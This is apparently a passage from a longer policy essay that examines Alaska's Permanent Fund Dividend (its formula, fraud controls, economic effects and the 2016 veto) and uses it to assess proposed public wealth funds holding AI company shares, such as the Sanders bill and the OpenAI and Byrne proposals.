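Alaska voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976, in the early years of the state's oil wealth. The state constitution requires at least 25% of certain oil and mineral revenues, mainly royalties, to go into the fund. The state invests the money and can spend the earnings but not the principal (Fortune, 2025). The fund has grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

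Alaska's first dividend law gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so a newcomer would have received $50 and someone with 21 years in the state $1,050. In June 1982, the US Supreme Court struck down the law because it treated residents unequally based on how long they had lived there. Alaska paid equal dividends of $1,000 that year instead.

The formula that the state later adopted is still in its statutes:

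Dividend = 50% × 21% × (N₁ + N₂ + N₃ + N₄ + N₅) / E

Here N₁ to N₅ are the fund's net income in each of the last five fiscal years, and E is the number of eligible residents. FindLaw reproduces the section containing the 21% figure, and the Alaska Legislature's *CS for House Bill No. 276* restates the rule that half of the resulting amount goes to dividends. Since 20% of a five-year total equals the average year's income, the formula pays out slightly more than half of an average year's income. If income averaged $4.4 billion and 630,000 people qualified, each would receive about $3,670 before deductions. Unrealised gains don't count, so a rise in share prices doesn't affect the dividend until the fund sells the shares.

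In 2018, the state also began to draw up to a fixed percentage of the fund each year to pay for public services as well as dividends. The limit was 5.25% at first, according to Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018), and is now 5%. It is calculated from the fund's average market value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. Leaving out the latest year lets lawmakers know the amount well before they write the budget. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the limit is about $4 billion, which implies an average value of about $80 billion, well below the fund's current size.

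The percentage limits the total withdrawal, but the legislature decides each year how much of it residents receive. For several years it informally gave them 25%, according to Stone (2025), but it has since given them less. The dividend it approved for 2025 was expected to cost $685.3 million, or 18% of that year's withdrawal.

| Year | Payment per person | People paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
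| 2020 | $992 | 630,937 | $626 million |
| 2021 | $1,114 | 636,895 | $710 million |
| 2022 | $3,284 | 625,912 | $2,055 million |
| 2023 | $1,312 | 624,354 | $819 million |
| 2024 | $1,702 | 624,489 | $1,063 million |
| 2025 | $1,000 | over 600,000 | $685 million (budgeted) |
| 2026 | $1,200 | nearly 600,000 | about $720 million |

The figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The 2026 payment includes $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The number of recipients comes from Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Someone who qualified every year since 1982 has received about $55,000 in total.

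The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) points out that lawmakers have tended to approve larger dividends in election years. From 2021 to 2026, payments averaged $2,062 in election years and $1,142 in other years. But each average covers only three years, and oil prices also affect the dividend. Sabbatini attributes the extra $200 in 2026 to high oil prices during the Iran war. Without it, the dividend would have equaled the 2025 payment, the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

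### What a cheat can gain

Under the per-person dividend in the running example, Z would still receive $5 even if it played its own songs a million times. Splitting a novel into ten parts or uploading 10,000 AI-made songs wouldn't increase the payment either, because it doesn't depend on how many works someone has or how much they are used. The payments also can't become concentrated, since the top 1% of recipients always get 1% of the money.

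Z can gain only by claiming to be more than one person. Suppose Z also claims for two people who have left the state and one who never existed. The $30 is then divided among nine claims instead of six, each worth $3.33, and Z collects $13.33. This is identity splitting again, but it is harder than it was for Michael Smith, who could invent a performer in seconds. Each extra dividend claim needs a believable person who has lived in Alaska for a year and intends to stay indefinitely, and a child also needs an eligible adult sponsor.

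If the pool were fixed, one false claim for the 2026 payment would cost each of the other recipients about a fifth of a cent. As with fake streams, no single victim has much reason to notice, so the state has to look for fraud itself.

Most of the reported cases involve real people who no longer qualify. One fisherman collected dividends while spending long periods elsewhere and buying about 50 resident hunting and fishing licences in Montana, according to the Peninsula Clarion. Prosecutors accused a mother of filing 24 false applications for herself and her five children over four years, after the family had left Alaska. The applications would have been worth $31,872 if the state had paid them all. She told an investigator that she had last applied in 2017, according to Alaska Public Media's *Woman with 5 kids accused of 24 fraudulent Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (2024).

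Using stolen identities is closer to Smith's method. In 2022, a man in Pennsylvania applied in the names of seven other people and used software to make six of the applications appear to come from Alaska. The applications would have paid him $22,988, but the state rejected all seven, and he later went to prison (Alaska Native News, *Pennsylvania man pleads guilty, receives prison time for 2022 PFD fraud scheme*).

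### The checks and what they cost

The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes in unusual detail how the state checks claims. Software flags applications with signs of a problem, such as a long absence or a tie to another state, for staff to review. Applicants must disclose absences totaling more than 90 days, though students, soldiers and some others can be away for much longer and still qualify.

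| Step in 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications received | about 678,700 |
| Flagged for review | 224,859 |
| Found eligible after review | 180,228 |
| Denied after review | 23,177 |
| Fraud tips received | 513 |
| Convictions | 15 |

At $1,606 each, the denied claims were worth about $37 million before appeals, more than four times the division's $8.3 million administrative cost. Many of these applicants may have misunderstood the rules on absences rather than cheated.

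A separate audit compared applications with changes of address reported to the postal service. It covered only 885 applications, and the division denied 627 of them. Records from other states can also be evidence against an applicant. In *In the Matter of B.D*, an Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings case about a 2025 dividend, the division's grounds for denial included voting and obtaining public benefits outside Alaska.

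The checks also affect honest applicants. In 2019, the division reversed its denial in 2,616 (65%) of the 4,003 first-stage appeals it decided. An appeal costs $25 unless the applicant is poor enough for a waiver, so some people with valid claims may not have appealed. Investigators cleared 459 fraud cases and found fraud in far fewer. While they investigate someone, the state can't decide on that person's current or later applications, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Report Fraud*.

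The state proved little fraud relative to the size of the programme. Courts ordered $84,332 in restitution in 2019, and the division sought another $209,292 through its own procedures. Together, these sums equal about 0.03% of the dividends paid. Undetected fraud could be much larger. In 1982, Alaska paid 470,897 dividends, more than its estimated population of 464,300. Inaccurate population estimates or weak checks could explain the difference. By 2024, it was paying dividends to 84% of the population.

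Penalties discourage false claims. Someone convicted of fraud can face jail and a fine of up to $3,000, and may have to repay every dividend they ever received and lose all future ones. For a lifelong resident, that could mean repaying more than $50,000 over one false claim. The threat is weaker for an outsider using stolen names, because they have no dividends of their own to lose.

Administration cost about $13 per recipient in 2019, or 0.8% of the money paid out. The division's budget for fiscal 2026 was $9.4 million to $9.6 million, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *FY2026 Governor’s Budget Overview* (2025). That is about 1.4% of the money paid out in the smaller 2025 dividend. The cost depends on the number of claims, so it hardly falls when the dividend does.

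The cost of checking eligibility would be a serious problem for a small AI dividend. At Mistral's reported rates, every €1 billion of European AI revenue would raise only about two to three cents for each EU resident, and checking each person's eligibility would cost hundreds of times as much. A government could reduce this cost by adding the payment to an existing benefit or tax credit, but below some amount it makes more sense to spend the money collectively.

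### Poverty, inequality and work

The dividend's effect on poverty is easiest to see in places with little paid work. Berman (2018), in *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples*, used census data to compare household incomes with and without the dividend. He found that the dividend reduced the poverty rate among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28% to less than 22%. The effect has weakened over time as the dividend has lost value.

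This kind of comparison subtracts the dividend from people's incomes and assumes nothing else would change. If people worked less because of the dividend, the comparison would exaggerate how much the dividend helped them. Economists therefore need to know what Alaskans would have earned without it.

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) estimates the dividend's effect on the labor market by comparing Alaska with a "synthetic control" after the dividend began. No single state resembles Alaska, so the control is a weighted average of other states, with weights chosen to match Alaska closely before the dividend. Repeating the comparison for states that had no dividend shows how large a gap between a state and its control can arise by chance.

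They found no effect on the share of people with jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. One explanation is that some people cut their hours, while others found work because Alaskans spent their dividends locally. Consistent with this, employment responded more favourably in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell outside the state.

The result is good evidence against a large fall in employment, but it comes from one state with an unusual economy. Alaska went through an oil boom and bust in the same decades, so other states are an imperfect comparison. The payments were also too small to live on, and a dividend of $20,000 a year could affect work quite differently.

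The evidence on inequality is less settled. If everyone's other income stays the same, an equal payment must reduce the Gini index:

New index = old index × average income / (average income + dividend)

Suppose average income is $40,000 per person and the index is 43. A dividend of $1,200 lowers the index to 41.7, and one of $3,650 lowers it to 39.4. But Kozminski and Baek (2017), in *Can an oil-rich economy reduce its income inequality?*, analysed Alaska's record over time and found that the dividend increased inequality, possibly because richer households invest their dividends while poorer ones spend them. I give this study less weight than the employment study. The dividend tends to rise after good years for investments, which also raise top incomes, and it is hard to separate the two effects using one state's history.

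Courts, tax authorities and other creditors can take most or all of an eligible person's dividend to cover debts. In 2019, they collected $44 million, about 4% of the dividend money, and 6,118 people received nothing.

### The 2016 veto

The legislature followed the formula until 2016, when low oil prices had left Alaska with a large deficit. Lawmakers approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends that May. In June, Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut the amount to $695.65 million. The legislature met in July but didn't vote on overriding the veto. Residents received $1,022, about half of what they had expected.

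State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula automatically transferred the money to residents and that the governor couldn't veto the transfer. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State* in August 2017.

The court based its ruling on a clause in the state constitution that forbids reserving state revenue for a special purpose. The 1976 amendment that created the fund made an exception for putting oil money into it. The court held that this exception didn't cover spending the fund's income, which is "subject to normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes", according to the opinion as quoted by the Alaska Department of Law. A formula in an ordinary law therefore can't guarantee anyone a dividend. Lawmakers have to approve the money each year, and the governor can reduce it.

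Neither Alaska's governors nor its legislature has consistently wanted smaller payments. Governor Mike Dunleavy has repeatedly proposed a full dividend, and the legislature has refused. For 2026, he proposed about $3,650 per recipient, costing roughly $2.4 billion in total. The Alaska Office of Management and Budget's *Overview of the FY2027 Governor’s Budget* (2026) projected a $1.53 billion deficit under that plan, compared with a $150 million surplus if the state paid $1,000 again. The state's main reserve held just under $3 billion, so two such deficits would have emptied it.

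The legislature was probably right not to drain the reserve, but it could have raised taxes instead. Alaska has no personal income tax or statewide sales tax. Reducing the dividend is politically easier than raising taxes because the state can do it by leaving money in an account. The state also diverts smaller amounts before the money reaches residents. In 2019, it took $17.8 million from the dividend's funding to pay for prisoners' health care.

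After the ruling, Wielechowski called for putting the old formula in the constitution, where no governor could veto it, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2017). The legislature would have to approve the change before a public vote, so lawmakers would have to agree to give up control of the money. The state would also have to pay the dividend even when schools or hospitals needed the money more. The constitution could instead guarantee a share of each year's withdrawal, which would at least rise and fall with what the state could afford.

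### Why a cut costs poor households more

An equal dividend raises poor households' incomes by a larger percentage than rich households' incomes, so cutting it takes a larger percentage from the poor. The 2026 payment was $2,450 less per person than the governor proposed, or $9,800 less for a family of four. The table compares that loss with a flat income tax that takes the same amount from a family with $100,000 of other income.

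| Family's other income | Loss from the dividend cut | Loss from a 9.8% tax |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $9,800 (33%) | $2,940 (9.8%) |
| $100,000 | $9,800 (9.8%) | $9,800 (9.8%) |
| $300,000 | $9,800 (3.3%) | $29,400 (9.8%) |

The cut works like a tax of $2,450 on every eligible adult and child. Larger families lose more, and people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere lose nothing. *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026) argues that a full dividend gives ordinary Alaskan families a kind of income that elsewhere goes mainly to the well-off. In 2024, the richest fifth of American households averaged about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and similar income, while the middle fifth averaged about $1,300.

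Keithley campaigns against dividend cuts, and his argument leaves out how the state spends the money it keeps. The state's two largest departments run health care and education, so a poor family may be better off overall if it gains more than $9,800 in services. That would be a reason to fund the services, but it doesn't explain why the poor family should contribute as much towards them as the rich one.

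### Norway's fund without a dividend

Norway also saves its oil money in a public fund, but doesn't pay a dividend to individuals. The state deposits its net petroleum income, and each year parliament takes out money to help pay for public services. Under a fiscal guideline, withdrawals should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation, currently estimated at 3%. Norwegians receive their share as health care, education, pensions and lower taxes than they would otherwise pay.

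Spending oil money on public services, as Norway does, removes the need to check claims for a separate payment. Nobody can collect an extra payment by inventing a resident, though people can still cheat the programmes that the money supports. This approach also makes each person's benefit harder to see. A Norwegian who rarely uses public services may gain less than one who uses them often, and neither can say exactly how much of their benefit came from oil.

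Supporters of Alaska's dividend hoped that a yearly cheque would give residents a personal reason to protect the fund. It may have done so, since the fund is still growing after 50 years. But Norway has built a far larger fund without paying a dividend, so a cheque can't be essential to protecting one. Residents' personal stake also hasn't protected the dividend. Alaska now keeps more than four-fifths of each year's withdrawal for its budget, which makes its system more like Norway's than it was meant to be under the original formula.

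A government that set up a similar fund, such as one holding shares in AI companies, could combine the two approaches by paying residents a fixed part of each withdrawal and spending the rest. Residents could then see if politicians reduced the residents' part. Alaska's experience suggests that the split has to be legally binding from the start, because a government that already depends on the money has little reason to limit its own access.

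## Proposed public funds holding shares in AI companies

Alaska built its fund from oil that the state owned. A public fund for AI would need another source of assets, because private investors own most of the leading companies. The most ambitious proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take half of these companies' shares. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026.

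### How the Sanders bill would collect shares

Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares, not cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. The company would keep its money and equipment, but an investor's 10% stake would fall to 5%. The Treasury would receive every class of share in the existing proportions, so founders couldn't keep control through a special class with extra votes.

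The tax would apply to any company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. That business includes developing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, running AI data centres, making chips for them and producing advanced robots. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objects in *An End to AI Competition?* that the threshold probably reaches well beyond the industry's leading firms. A maker of warehouse robots could owe half its shares even if it had never trained a model on anyone's writing.

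Some large AI companies also sell advertising, software or groceries. The bill would give them 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, and the tax would then apply only to the AI part. The new company couldn't share directors with other kinds of business, lend to them or own shares in them. Ninety days is very little time to separate a search engine from AI models that run in the same data centres.

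Sanders calls the tax one-time, but a company would also have to give the fund one share for every share it later issued to an investor or employee. This would keep the fund's stake from falling below half.

### A payment of about $1,000

The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, and a 5% payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That payout would total $350 billion, or $1,029 each for about 340 million people, before the fund's running costs.

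The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing. Congress would decide how to split the money, much as Alaska's legislature does, so the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a particular payment. If Congress spent half on services, the payment would be about $515.

The payment would also follow share prices closely. The bill averages the fund's month-end values over a single fiscal year.

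| Share prices | Average value of the fund | 5% payout | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $7.00 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| Halve midway through the year | $5.25 trillion | $262.5 billion | $772 |
| Halve before the year begins | $3.50 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |

Under Alaska's five-year average, halved prices would lower the payment only to about $926 in the first year they counted. Alaska's lawmakers also know the figure in advance, while under the Sanders bill nobody could calculate it exactly until the year was over.

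Sanders' office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have paid nothing for the shares. But if share prices halved, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion, and Congress would have to cut the payments or find other money for any services that depended on them.

### Why 5% of the value may not be available in cash

A fund with $7 trillion in shares can have almost no money to pay out, because it receives cash when companies pay dividends, and fast-growing companies often pay none. The companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion, since private owners would receive the other half. If the companies paid 1% of their value instead, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person.

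The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, although under the bill no payout can require it to. It would need to sell about 4% of its holding, or $280 billion of shares, every year. Those sales could push share prices down, and after ten years the fund's stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 33%. The fund could also use its votes to demand larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

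Unlisted companies create another difficulty because the Treasury would have to value them using recent share sales, an appraisal or another reasonable method. A generous appraisal would raise the amount Congress could spend without adding any cash, which might tempt a government that wanted bigger payments before an election to overvalue the shares.

### Who would vote the shares

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader for four seats and the Speaker of the House for three. A party that controlled both chambers would therefore write every list, but no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Five seats would be for people representing or experienced in labour, large public or institutional funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security.

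Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies or take jobs with them for five years after leaving. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority. It couldn't win a vote if every other shareholder opposed it, but some shareholders rarely vote, so it would usually win. It would also choose as many board members as its shares allowed. They would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the company's financial interests.

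The dividend could work against the listed goals, which do not include high returns. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Suppose the commission delayed a new generation of models for safety reasons and the fund lost 10% of its value. Each person's payment could fall by about $103, or $412 for a family of four. Voters who wanted the money would then have a reason to oppose the delay.

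### OpenAI's fund and Byrne's fund

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026. According to Brave New Coin, AI companies would supply part of the starting money, and the fund would pay its returns directly to citizens. The Decoder reports that the fund would invest in both AI companies and the broader economy, and that OpenAI warned that the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

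By July, OpenAI was in early talks with the Trump administration about giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1% to 5% and says that donated shares would replace taxpayers' money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that other leading AI companies do the same.

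Even if every company behind Sanders' $7 trillion estimate gave 5%, the fund would hold $700 billion, and paying out 5% of that would give each person about $103. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the offer a bad bargain because such a fund would either depend on hype or fall far short of covering the damage from AI.

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). The fund would take a share of the gains when British public money, infrastructure or data helps a company create private value. One of his examples is electricity. Another 315 data-centre projects had applied for grid connections by July, and some companies have received connection dates as late as 2033. A connection several years earlier would be worth a lot to a developer, and the government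 could ask for shares in return.

| | Sanders | OpenAI | Byrne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | A tax of half of each large AI company's shares | Partly contributions from AI companies | A share of gains that public assets help create |
| Recipients | The US public, through payments and services | US citizens, through direct payments | The British public |
| Control | A commission with votes and board seats | A nationally managed fund | A permanent public fund, expanding the UK Sovereign AI Fund |

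Byrne's version resembles a bargain more than a tax, which should make companies less likely to resist it. But it would miss some companies, because one that trained its models abroad and sold them to British customers might never need a British grid connection or dataset. In *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (2026), Byrne cites a poll in which 65% of respondents expected AI's benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected society to share them fairly. A fund that missed the largest foreign companies might not change many of those people's minds.

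### Status in Washington

The Sanders bill has not become law. Fortune (2026) reported that it had no cosponsors in June, and Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake. On June 5 he told reporters that the government could make Americans "a partnership in this revolution", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. When Sanders published his bill two weeks later, the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with one. Fortune cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares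 to fund Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children.

Bessent's plan would pay a different group of people, and a childless worker who lost a job to AI would receive nothing from it. If the accounts held the shares directly, the government wouldn't need cash to make the payments, but it would also give up the large block of votes that Sanders wants the public to have.

### How companies could avoid the tax

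With equal payments, recipients could gain little from manipulation except by using false identities, but the companies that pay could gain a great deal. An AI company worth $4 billion would owe nothing if it earned $199 million a year, but its owners would lose half of the company if it earned $201 million. They would be better off turning customers away unless growth eventually made the company worth more than $8 billion. Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams creates a similar sudden change at a threshold, but with very little money at stake.

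The simplest way to try to avoid owing shares is to split one company into several, each with receipts below $200 million, which is a form of identity splitting by the payer. The bill counters this by combining the receipts of companies under common control. Buying back shares wouldn't help either, because repurchases don't reduce the number of shares the company owes.

Bundling would be harder to stop. Suppose a software company earns $5 billion a year from office subscriptions that include an AI assistant. If it attributes only $190 million of that to AI, it stays below the threshold and doesn't have to separate its businesses. Spotify's bundles reduced songwriters' royalties similarly. The bill would make businesses report large purchases from AI suppliers, but the reported price of a bundle doesn't show how much of it was for AI.

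A company that did have to separate could try to leave its most valuable assets outside the AI part, because after the tax the original owners would keep only half the AI company's value but all of the other company's. For example, the untaxed company could keep a patent or a well-known brand and charge the AI company for using it.

The bill has some protection against underpayment, including a penalty calculated as if the tax rate were 60%. Some foreign companies that took over American AI businesses would also count as American, for example if the old owners kept more than half of the shares. This rule wouldn't stop founders from starting their next company abroad. The bill's definition of an AI company doesn't mention nationality, but the United States would struggle to make a company with no American operations issue shares to it.

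### The effect on investment

Taking shares from existing companies can't undo investments they have already made. But the tax would also apply to companies that crossed the threshold later, so investors in new companies would expect it. Suppose a start-up has a one in ten chance of becoming worth $10 billion and otherwise fails. Its expected value to investors is $1 billion without the tax and $500 million with it. If the start-up cost $700 million to fund, it would be worth funding only without the tax.

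The rule on later share issues would discourage investment further. If a company worth $100 billion and half owned by the fund raised $10 billion, the new investors would need shares worth $10 billion. The fund would still own half of the company, so those shares would come entirely out of the original private owners' half. The original owners would gain only if the investment made the company worth more than $120 billion. The $10 billion would therefore have to add over $20 billion in value, compared with over $10 billion if the fund's stake shrank along with everyone else's.

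Companies could get around this by borrowing, since the fund would bear half the cost of repaying the debt. But companies with more debt are more likely to fail when business is bad, and the fund would own half of each of them. Paying employees in shares would also become more expensive than paying them in cash.

Sanders might accept lower investment, since he wants AI to develop more slowly. But accepting it conflicts with the hope that rapid growth will eventually pay for everyone's health care and housing. A voluntary 5% stake, as OpenAI suggests, would discourage investors much less but also raise much less money.

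### A state that owns what it regulates

A government that owns shares in an AI company loses money when its regulation lowers the company's value. If a safety rule lowered that value by $100 billion, a 50% stake would lose $50 billion and a 5% stake $5 billion. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that even the smaller stake raises questions about regulatory conflicts. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) objects that the state would have an incentive to make sure the companies never failed.

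Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public owner as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. On this view, 5% of the shares could be a low price for government protection.

The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. Congress could still use other money, and would face more pressure to do so if every household received a payment that depended on AI shares. The bill also requires the commission to publish its votes and forbids it to coordinate rival companies. The ban on coordination could be hard to follow, because the fund would own half of each rival and is supposed to promote the same goals in all of them.

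Supporters of public ownership think careful design can manage these conflicts. In *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, Ma (2026) uses examples from the United States, South Korea and Singapore to argue that public funds can keep ownership separate from regulation. He also wants governments to reinvest some of the proceeds rather than pay them all out as dividends. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

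The federal government already has a version of this conflict, because it taxes corporate profits at 21% and so loses revenue when a rule makes companies less profitable. But that tax covers every industry, while the Sanders fund would give the government a very large interest in a few named companies.

### A fund tied to one industry

Norway and Alaska used oil money to buy other assets, so their funds can keep growing if oil loses its value. A fund that held only AI shares would not have this protection if AI companies lost value. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are too different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds for the comparison to work. OpenAI's plan avoids much of the risk of holding only AI shares by investing more widely. The commission could sell some AI shares and buy others, but each sale would reduce its control over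 the companies.

A public fund concentrated in AI shares could partly insure workers against losing income to AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that as machines replace labour, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots". If so, AI shares would rise as workers lost income. A translator whose work disappeared would then receive a larger dividend from an AI fund than from one that also held shares in struggling companies.

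This insurance fails if a crash in AI shares causes a wider recession, because people could then lose their jobs and most of their dividend in the same year. A dividend of about $1,000 a year would also replace only a small part of a lost salary.

### From common contribution to equal shares

The bill justifies the fund on the grounds that AI's value comes from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations, and that the American people should therefore receive the benefits. It does not adequately show why these contributions justify equal payments.

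If people deserve money because they contributed, those who contributed more seem to deserve more. Suppose a developer trained a model on 80 texts by X, 18 by Y, two by Z and none by Ann, Ben or Cam. The table shows $30 divided in three ways: by contribution, equally among all six people, and equally among residents if Y lives abroad.

| Person | By number of texts | Equal shares | Equal shares, residents only |
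|---|---|---|---|
| X | $24.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Y | $5.40 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| Z | $0.60 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Ann, Ben and Cam | $0.00 each | $5.00 each | $6.00 each |

Not knowing how much each person contributed doesn't make the contributions equal, though equal shares could be defended on the ground that nobody can measure contributions well enough to divide the money any other way. The judges in Rowntree's case against PRS rejected equal payments even though nobody knew who had earned the unmatched royalties. The bill also refers to "every man, woman and child", although some people have obviously published thousands of pages and a newborn has published nothing.

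A better premise is that most of AI's value comes from a common inheritance. A model learns from languages, proofs and techniques that people developed over centuries, and no one alive can claim to have created them. If everyone is an equal heir, everyone should receive an equal share of that part of the value. X could still claim an extra payment for recent novels, which an equal dividend alone wouldn't provide. The argument also applies better to a chatbot than to the chip factories and data centres that the bill would tax at the same rate.

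Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* argues that AI companies should contribute shares to a Citizens' Ownership Fund because AI rests on decades of research, education and infrastructure paid for by taxpayers. Byrne makes a similar argument. Taxpayer funding alone doesn't justify equal dividends, since some people paid far more tax than others. The argument also needs the premise that a government spends public money on behalf of all its citizens equally, which many people already accept because each citizen has one vote.

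Unlike public spending, training data gives no reason to pay only one country's residents, because people all over the world wrote it. In *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, The Commons quotes Sanders' rationale that AI was "built on the collective knowledge of humanity". That gives no reason to pay only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. If the fund divided its $350 billion among everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $42 instead of $1,029.

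Supporters could reply that each government is responsible for its own people and that other countries can set up their own funds, but only countries with large AI companies have many shares to take. Kenya could tax AI services sold to Kenyan customers, as the European levy proposals would do in the EU, but its revenue would then depend on how much Kenyans spent on AI, regardless of how much they had written.
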